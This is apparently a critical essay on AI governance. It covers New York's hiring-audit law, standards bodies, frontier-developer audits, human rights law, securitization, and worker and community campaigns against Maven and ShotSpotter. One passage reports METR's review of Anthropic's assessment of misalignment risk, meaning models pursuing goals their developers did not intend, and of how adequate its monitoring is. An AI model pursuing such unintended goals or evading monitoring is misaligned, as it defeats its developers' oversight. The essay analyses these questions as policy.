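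Wright and colleagues show why nobody can know whether the 95% of employers with no audit on their websites broke the law. An employer might not use such a tool, might have decided that its tool fell outside the definition, or might have commissioned an audit and hidden an embarrassing result. They call this uncertainty "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered their letters, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Another company had stopped using its tools for jobs in New York. The sample came largely from employers that recruit Cornell graduates, so it is weak evidence about shops or warehouses.

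The law also gives employers a reason not to publish audits. Wright and colleagues calculate that the maximum fine is $547,500 a year. A discrimination lawsuit can cost far more, and a published audit may give the plaintiffs evidence. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the audits Wright and colleagues found were below 0.8. It is more plausible that employers mostly publish audits that make them look good than that hiring software is fairer than its critics suppose.

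Gerchick and colleagues searched for longer and found 116 audits by November 2024, covering about 2% of the Fortune 500. They also found that impact ratios can mislead because auditors leave out the many applicants who don't state their race or sex. If, in the example above, another 50 applicants hadn't stated their sex, and all were women who didn't advance, the women's selection rate would fall to 40 out of 150 and their impact ratio from 0.8 to 0.53. This is a worst case, but Gerchick and colleagues show that missing data could often hide a violation of the four-fifths rule.

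Enforcement was also weak. The State Comptroller examined how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective". The department found one problem in the published audits of 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. Three quarters of the staff's test calls to the city's complaints line never reached the department.

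Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that one test caller was told to complain to the employer. Their firm offers help with such audits and so gains from stricter enforcement. They report that the agency fully accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations but refused to study why it received so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations without them. The agency said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but under this law a regulator would see none whether or not employers were complying.

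The 32 companies came from lists compiled at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union. Compulsory publication was therefore useful, since it let researchers collect the audits and the Comptroller use them to check the regulator. But the review covered only companies that had posted an audit, so an employer that posted nothing faced less scrutiny.

The law's history supports the chapter's thesis fairly strongly. Gerchick and colleagues cite research showing that industry lobbying shaped the definition of a covered tool, the part of the law that lets employers avoid its requirements. Still, enforcement can change with the people in charge. The agency has more money and staff and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who used to head consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. In *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), WilmerHale tells corporate clients to expect tougher investigations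 and to inventory their hiring tools. More investigators could ask companies how much weight they give a score, though the companies would still be free to change that weight.

### Who writes the standards

Local Law 144 also shows why regulators want standards. The law prescribes no common format for audits and no central place to keep them. Some employers posted PDFs and others web pages, and several overwrote the previous year's audit with the new one. Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours finding the documents and making them comparable. Businesses also want clear rules. Tomkowitz (2026), in *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals*, told the New York City Council on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that companies cannot judge their duties or costs when a law refers to standards that nobody has written yet.

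Stark and colleagues worry about who writes the standards. When they wrote, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) were drafting two documents on AI, both published in 2022. ISO/IEC 22989 defines terms, and ISO/IEC 23053 describes the parts of a machine learning system. The definitions may matter, because New York's experience suggests that a definition can determine who has to obey a law. A later standard, ISO/IEC 42001 of 2023, is more open to the chapter's criticism. A company can be certified as having a system for managing AI, but this doesn't guarantee that any particular product is fair.

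The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body, had started a certification programme that required participants to hold corporate membership of its standards association. This is a good example of industry paying to take part in governance. The IEEE's draft standard on face analysis, P7013, fits the thesis less well, because its working group planned a rating system for contexts in which nobody should use the technology, as well as definitions for checking the diversity of face data. Few of the ethics statements that Greene and colleagues studied had gone that far.

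NIST's work has also broadened since Stark and colleagues criticised its 2019 plan for concentrating on benchmarks and tools and neglecting AI's effects on society. The agency's AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023, covers harms to communities and the environment, but companies are not required to follow it.

Standards matter more when a law relies on them. Under the EU's AI Act, a company that follows the official European standards for a high-risk system is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. The Act calls for an "appropriate" level of accuracy, for instance, and somebody has to turn that into a test an inspector can run. The argument for leaving this to industry engineers is that they know the systems. One objection is that deciding how many wrongful rejections to tolerate is political. Another is that companies can afford to send people to years of committee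 meetings, while tenants' groups and trade unions usually can't.

Delay is another risk, and the Chamber's testimony comes close to providing the worked example that the chapter lacks. Tomkowitz asked that standards come before enforcement. That is fair to a small business facing a vague rule, but it lets slow standard-setting hold up the law, as the Commission's proposal to postpone the AI Act's high-risk duties shows. Tomkowitz also suggested that New York State's new RAISE Act might make the city's bills unnecessary, although the Act regulates the largest AI developers and the city's package also dealt with chatbots and AI advertisements. Stark and colleagues had described this tactic of stressing one governance mechanism to put off another.

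Legislators can avoid choosing between vague law and industry standards by putting a specific number in the law, as Virginia did. Or they can at least set a date after which a law applies whether or not the standards are finished.

### Audits of the largest AI developers

Governments have now adopted some of the binding duties that Stark and colleagues found missing. Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, the companies that build the most advanced AI models. The audits begin in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE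 Act* (2026). A revenue threshold is much harder to evade than a rule that depends on how heavily a hiring manager weighs a score.

An auditor still needs access to a company's internal information. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning its models' pursuit of goals their developers did not intend. In its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

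METR reached these conclusions partly through access that Anthropic had granted. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public report led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR used this access to criticise Anthropic, which counts against the view that outside scrutiny only lends a company legitimacy. But a company that grants access voluntarily can withdraw it after a bad review, so the Illinois audits will be more useful if the auditors can demand the evidence they need.

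## Human rights, national security and the movements proposed as alternatives

Supporters of a human rights approach argue that governments can start from existing law, whereas Illinois had to pass a new law before anyone could require audits of AI developers. The campaigners behind the Toronto Declaration, one of the seven statements in the 2019 study, make this case on the declaration's *Human rights and AI* page. They consider ethics necessary, but write that ethical principles "are not universal, measurable or enforceable". Chatham House, a British foreign policy institute, also describes human rights as a flexible baseline that most AI governance initiatives have overlooked.

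Daniel Munro, a policy researcher at the University of Toronto, sets out the advantages and difficulties of a human rights approach in *Artificial Intelligence Needs an Ethics Framework* (2019), which the Global Solutions Initiative republished. By then the organisation AlgorithmWatch had collected more than 80 sets of AI ethics guidelines. Human rights offer one shared language in place of these many sets, put dignity before profit and already have wide legitimacy.

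The first difficulty Munro identifies is enforcement. Governments wrote human rights law to restrain states, and the United Nations' 2011 principles on business and human rights give companies guidance without strong penalties. The second is abstract wording. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights forbids "arbitrary" interference with privacy, but reasonable people can disagree about whether it is arbitrary for a company to track people in a public square after putting up a warning sign. Finally, human rights set minimal standards and barely address how much inequality a society should accept. For example, a company could automate its warehouses, respect every worker's privacy and keep all the savings for its shareholders.

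Stark and colleagues consider this last problem the most serious. They also report criticisms that human rights law exports Western values and protects political rights better than economic ones. They note that Salesforce, a software company, has based its AI policy on human rights, although its workers had protested against its links to US immigration enforcement. They take this as a sign of how easily corporate and human rights language can overlap. Even so, they conclude that applying human rights "both carefully and radically" would benefit both AI and human rights.

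Stark, Greene and Hoffmann don't explain what a radical application of human rights would look like, but a Dutch case is one possible example. In February 2020 a court in The Hague stopped SyRI, a system that combined government records to flag people for possible welfare and tax fraud. Civil society groups and a trade union federation had sued. The court found that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life, partly because the public could not check how the system worked. The ruling is a clear exception to the claim that governance mechanisms have in practice supported state power.

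An English case from the same year had a weaker result. The Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had used live face recognition unlawfully, because the rules left officers too much discretion over whom to look for and where. The force later resumed using it under revised rules. Both courts relied on the same right, so the outcome depends largely on whether judges object to a system's purpose or only to its safeguards.

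In September 2024 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries, opened a treaty on AI and human rights for signature. The treaty lets each government decide how to deal with private companies, which leaves Munro's enforcement problem largely unsolved. It also excludes national defence and lets governments exempt activities that protect national security, so a government can keep a use of AI outside the treaty by classifying it as a security matter.

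### What happens when AI becomes a security issue

Securitization is the presentation of an issue as a security threat, which moves it out of ordinary politics. Governments then act faster and may break rules they would otherwise have to follow. Hansen and Nissenbaum (2009), in *Digital Disaster, Cyber Security, and the Copenhagen School*, identified three patterns that are especially strong in debates about computer security:

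- Hyper-securitization joins many severe threats into one disaster scenario, in which a damaged network rapidly brings down banks, public services and the military.
- Everyday security practices connect such scenarios to familiar experiences. Someone whose credit card details have been stolen may find it easier to believe that hackers could empty a country's banks.
- Technification treats an issue as one for technical experts, on the assumption that the goals the technology serves are politically neutral.

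Stark and colleagues quote the security scholar Barry Buzan's definition of hyper-securitization as a tendency to exaggerate threats and respond excessively. Hansen and Nissenbaum proposed dropping the part about exaggeration, so a warning about AI can fit their version and still be accurate. In August 2026, for example, OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks. The warning, as quoted in beSpacific's *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026), mentions hospitals and water treatment plants, services that everyone knows and needs. It fits the first two patterns, but that isn't evidence for or against what the companies claimed.

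Stark and colleagues argue that discussing AI in terms of security leaves policy to a few experts and lets industry and governments set the terms. They connect this to the expert oversight they found in ethics statements. They also point out that institutions present AI as a threat in the wrong hands while promoting it as a way to find threats.

In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The institute's original plans had included AI's effects on society. Ministers now emphasised weapons, cyberattacks and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The chapter's argument predicts this kind of narrowing. The change is weaker evidence that the public lost control, because an elected government announced it openly and other regulators still dealt with discrimination.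 But people who worried about biased welfare or policing systems could no longer expect help from the country's best-known AI testing body.

The cryptography announcements of December 2026 are a harder case. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) jointly disclosed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the mathematics that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government and consulted it on "what to disclose and when". They restricted access to the findings and did not publish their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries.

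The secrecy is meant to protect data, because replacing encryption takes years and a published method could help criminals or hostile states read the data before its owners had switched. The companies also said that the new standards designed to resist quantum computers do not share these weaknesses, and that they would move their own systems to such standards by the first half of 2027.

The public still had trouble judging the danger. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, describe a week of confusing messages. That Wednesday, the National Security Agency urged organisations to speed up encryption upgrades immediately, while the government, in a separate statement, denied any "immediate and widespread threat". Cryptocurrencies plunged, and shares in security companies soared. Earlier that week, Anthropic had announced a different, theoretical attack on the newer standards.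 Independent cryptographers judged that attack impractical, but they could not examine the secret weaknesses in the same way.

This is technification, since two companies and a few agencies hold the evidence and decide who sees it. It is also probably the right choice for now. The chapter has no test for telling necessary secrecy from secrecy that mainly protects those in charge. A reasonable test would be whether independent experts can check the findings in confidence, and whether the companies must publish once the danger has passed. The joint statement gives a target for upgrading systems but no date for releasing the methods.

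### Tech workers and the Maven contract

Stark and colleagues propose two social movements as alternatives to governance by experts. The first, Tech Won't Build It, grew out of protests by Google workers in 2018 and spread to Microsoft, Amazon, Salesforce and Palantir. The workers argued that they should have a say over military and immigration contracts because companies needed their labour to fulfil them. Engineers who stop work can delay a product and reduce profits, whereas a company is free to ignore its ethics advisers, as Axon's board discovered.

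The Google workers objected to Project Maven, a US Department of Defense programme. The chapter calls it a contract for autonomous weapons, which overstates what Google was doing. Munro describes the work as machine learning to improve drone surveillance and target identification, and Aradau and Bunz, in *Dismantling the apparatus of domination?* (2022), describe it as automated analysis of drone video. More than 4,000 employees protested, and Google agreed not to renew the contract.

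Google then published the AI principles that ruled out weapons. In October 2018 it withdrew from bidding for a $10 billion Pentagon cloud contract, partly because of those principles, so the protest affected more than one deal. But Microsoft won the contract a year later, and Munro reported in July 2019 that other companies were already taking over the work on Maven.

Google gradually returned to military work. In 2021 Google and Amazon agreed to provide cloud services to the Israeli government under the Project Nimbus contract. In December 2022 Google became one of four suppliers on a new Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion. It dropped its pledge on weapons in February 2025, and that December the Pentagon launched an AI platform for its staff with Google's Gemini as the first model.

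Palantir had become the main contractor for Maven's software. In the war on Iran that began in February 2026, the system helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). Google's workers had changed their employer's conduct for several years without stopping the programme. Their refusal may have delayed it or made it more expensive, but a customer as large as the Pentagon could find another supplier.

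Employers have also become less tolerant of protest. In April 2024 Google workers held sit-ins against Project Nimbus at offices in New York and California. Google called the police and dismissed about 50 people, by the organisers' count. Microsoft dismissed several workers in 2025 after protests over its sales to the Israeli military. American labour law protects employees who act together over their own pay and conditions, but its protection for protests about a customer's conduct is much less clear.

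Protest did not always fail. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some cloud and AI services to an Israeli military unit, after The Guardian reported that the unit had stored recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. The company credited the reporting, so it is hard to know how much the protests contributed. Still, journalists and workers together achieved a partial withdrawal, though Microsoft kept its other Israeli contracts.

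In the July open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Executives could accept this request more easily than a refusal to work on a contract. According to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in September, with support from the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

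A government rule could succeed where the Maven protest failed, because it could bind every supplier at once. But the government was Maven's customer, and workers can't rely on it to forbid its own purchase. Employees therefore have good reason to seek regulation when companies are racing each other, and to keep the option of refusing the work when the state wants the technology.

### The Movement for Black Lives and ShotSpotter

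The Movement for Black Lives, the second alternative, draws its authority from the communities that police surveillance affects. The Black Lives Matter movement began in 2013, after a jury acquitted George Zimmerman of murdering Trayvon Martin, a Black teenager. The Movement for Black Lives' policy platform calls for an end to mass surveillance of Black communities. Its approach is abolitionist, meaning that it seeks to end institutions such as prisons and police surveillance rather than improve them.

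According to Stark and colleagues, a company writing an ethics statement usually starts with a principle such as fairness and asks how to build a fair product. The platform instead starts with an ideal community that has no need for prisons, works out the principles such a community implies, and only then chooses policies and campaigns. It proposes more democratic control over the surveillance technology that public bodies buy and use. Greene and colleagues add that the movement wants to return the money spent on surveillance to the community.

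Chicago's campaign against ShotSpotter had similar aims to the movement's, though it was a separate project, and it had a clear outcome. ShotSpotter uses microphones to detect possible gunfire. Software and human reviewers assess the recordings, and the company alerts the police. Chicago signed a $33 million contract in 2018 and placed the sensors mainly in Black and Latino neighbourhoods on the South and West Sides. Opposition grew after March 2021, when an officer responding to an alert shot and killed 13-year-old Adam Toledo.

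That August the city's inspector general published an analysis of 50,176 alerts. Police had recorded evidence of a gun crime in 4,556 cases, or about 9%. The other alerts were not necessarily false, since a person can fire a gun and leave no evidence. The inspector general also found that some officers cited the frequency of alerts in an area as a reason to stop or search people there. The system therefore influenced how police treated residents even when its alerts led to no evidence of a gun crime.

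Brandon Johnson won the 2023 mayoral election after promising to end the contract. The police superintendent wanted to keep the system, as did most of the city council, including members from Black neighbourhoods who feared that nobody would call for help after some shootings. In September 2024 the council voted 33 to 14 to let the superintendent keep it. Johnson called the vote unlawful and let the contract expire days later. Homicides fell sharply in 2025, but they also fell in many other American cities, so one cannot tell from the decline whether the sensors had saved lives.

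Local campaigners persuaded the buyer to stop buying, which Google's workers could not do. A city can find another supplier too, but here the voters had chosen a mayor who opposed the purchase. The case also shows a difficulty with "democratic oversight", because the mayor and the council were both elected and they disagreed.

### Reform or abolition

The chapter describes the two movements' aims in much more detail than their achievements. It credits groups such as the Movement for Black Lives with helping to win local face recognition bans, but doesn't follow a campaign from demand to result. Stark, Greene and Hoffmann judge existing mechanisms by their practical effects, so the alternatives deserve the same test. Judging from the text, they would probably answer that the movements are examples of a different way to govern and that change will need "the work of many hands". That is fair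 for movements that were only a few years old, but it makes the comparison uneven.

Workers and communities are also divided. The Maven protesters made up roughly 5% of the workforce at Google's parent company. Aradau and Bunz point out that such campaigns leave out the poorly paid people, many of them in the Global South, who label the data. If helping to make a product gives someone a right to be heard, these workers have it too, although they have much less power to stop a project. In a 2020 Gallup poll, 81% of Black Americans wanted the police to spend at least as much time in their area as they already did. Many people in the communities the movement speaks for may therefore prefer better policing to its abolition.

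Stark and colleagues would probably reply that disagreement is part of politics. They praise the Movement for Black Lives for embracing conflict, and they describe politics as collective decision-making. They mention underpaid data workers elsewhere in the chapter, and could extend their argument about labour to include them. But they don't explain how a movement should settle internal disputes, or who should prevail when workers want a contract that a community opposes.

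Some uses of AI may deserve reform or even expansion. Aradau and Bunz describe VFRAME, a project that helps human rights researchers search thousands of hours of video from Syria for cluster munitions. Its makers had few real images to train the software on, so they created more by placing 3D models of the weapons in simulated conflict zones. The software also reduces the amount of violence researchers have to watch. Stark, Greene and Hoffmann could accept this example, since they want to "radically transform" AI and do not propose to abolish all of it. The abolitionist demand they admire concerns police and prisons. Uses that fall between human rights research and policing, such as a gunshot detector that sends an ambulance but no police officer, are harder to judge.

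Katz (2020) also offers a more radical criticism in *Artificial Whiteness*, which attacks "critical AI experts", who use the language of social justice while working with companies and the state. Katz's main targets are Data & Society and the AI Now Institute, two research centres with Microsoft funding. In proposing impact assessments, for example, AI Now assumed that companies would keep selling systems to the police and that agencies would expand their capacity to manage them. Katz argues that such reforms give police surveillance more money and legitimacy, and contrasts them with the work of the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition. The coalition asked people in heavily policed parts of Los Angeles what they needed, and many wanted food, shelter and places for children to play.

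Part of this criticism applies to Stark, Greene and Hoffmann, because Stark worked at Microsoft and the chapter cites AI Now when it gives impact assessments a qualified welcome. Katz also warns that academics adopt the word "abolition" while still arguing about cleaner data. But the main charge fits them poorly, because they locate the problem in corporate and state power and criticised Microsoft by name while Stark worked there.

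Chicago also complicates Katz's view of audits. The inspector general's figures gave ShotSpotter's opponents an argument that people with no interest in abolition could accept, rather than legitimising the technology. But an argument from poor results does not rule out a better product, and around the time the contract ended, the city was asking companies what technology might replace ShotSpotter.
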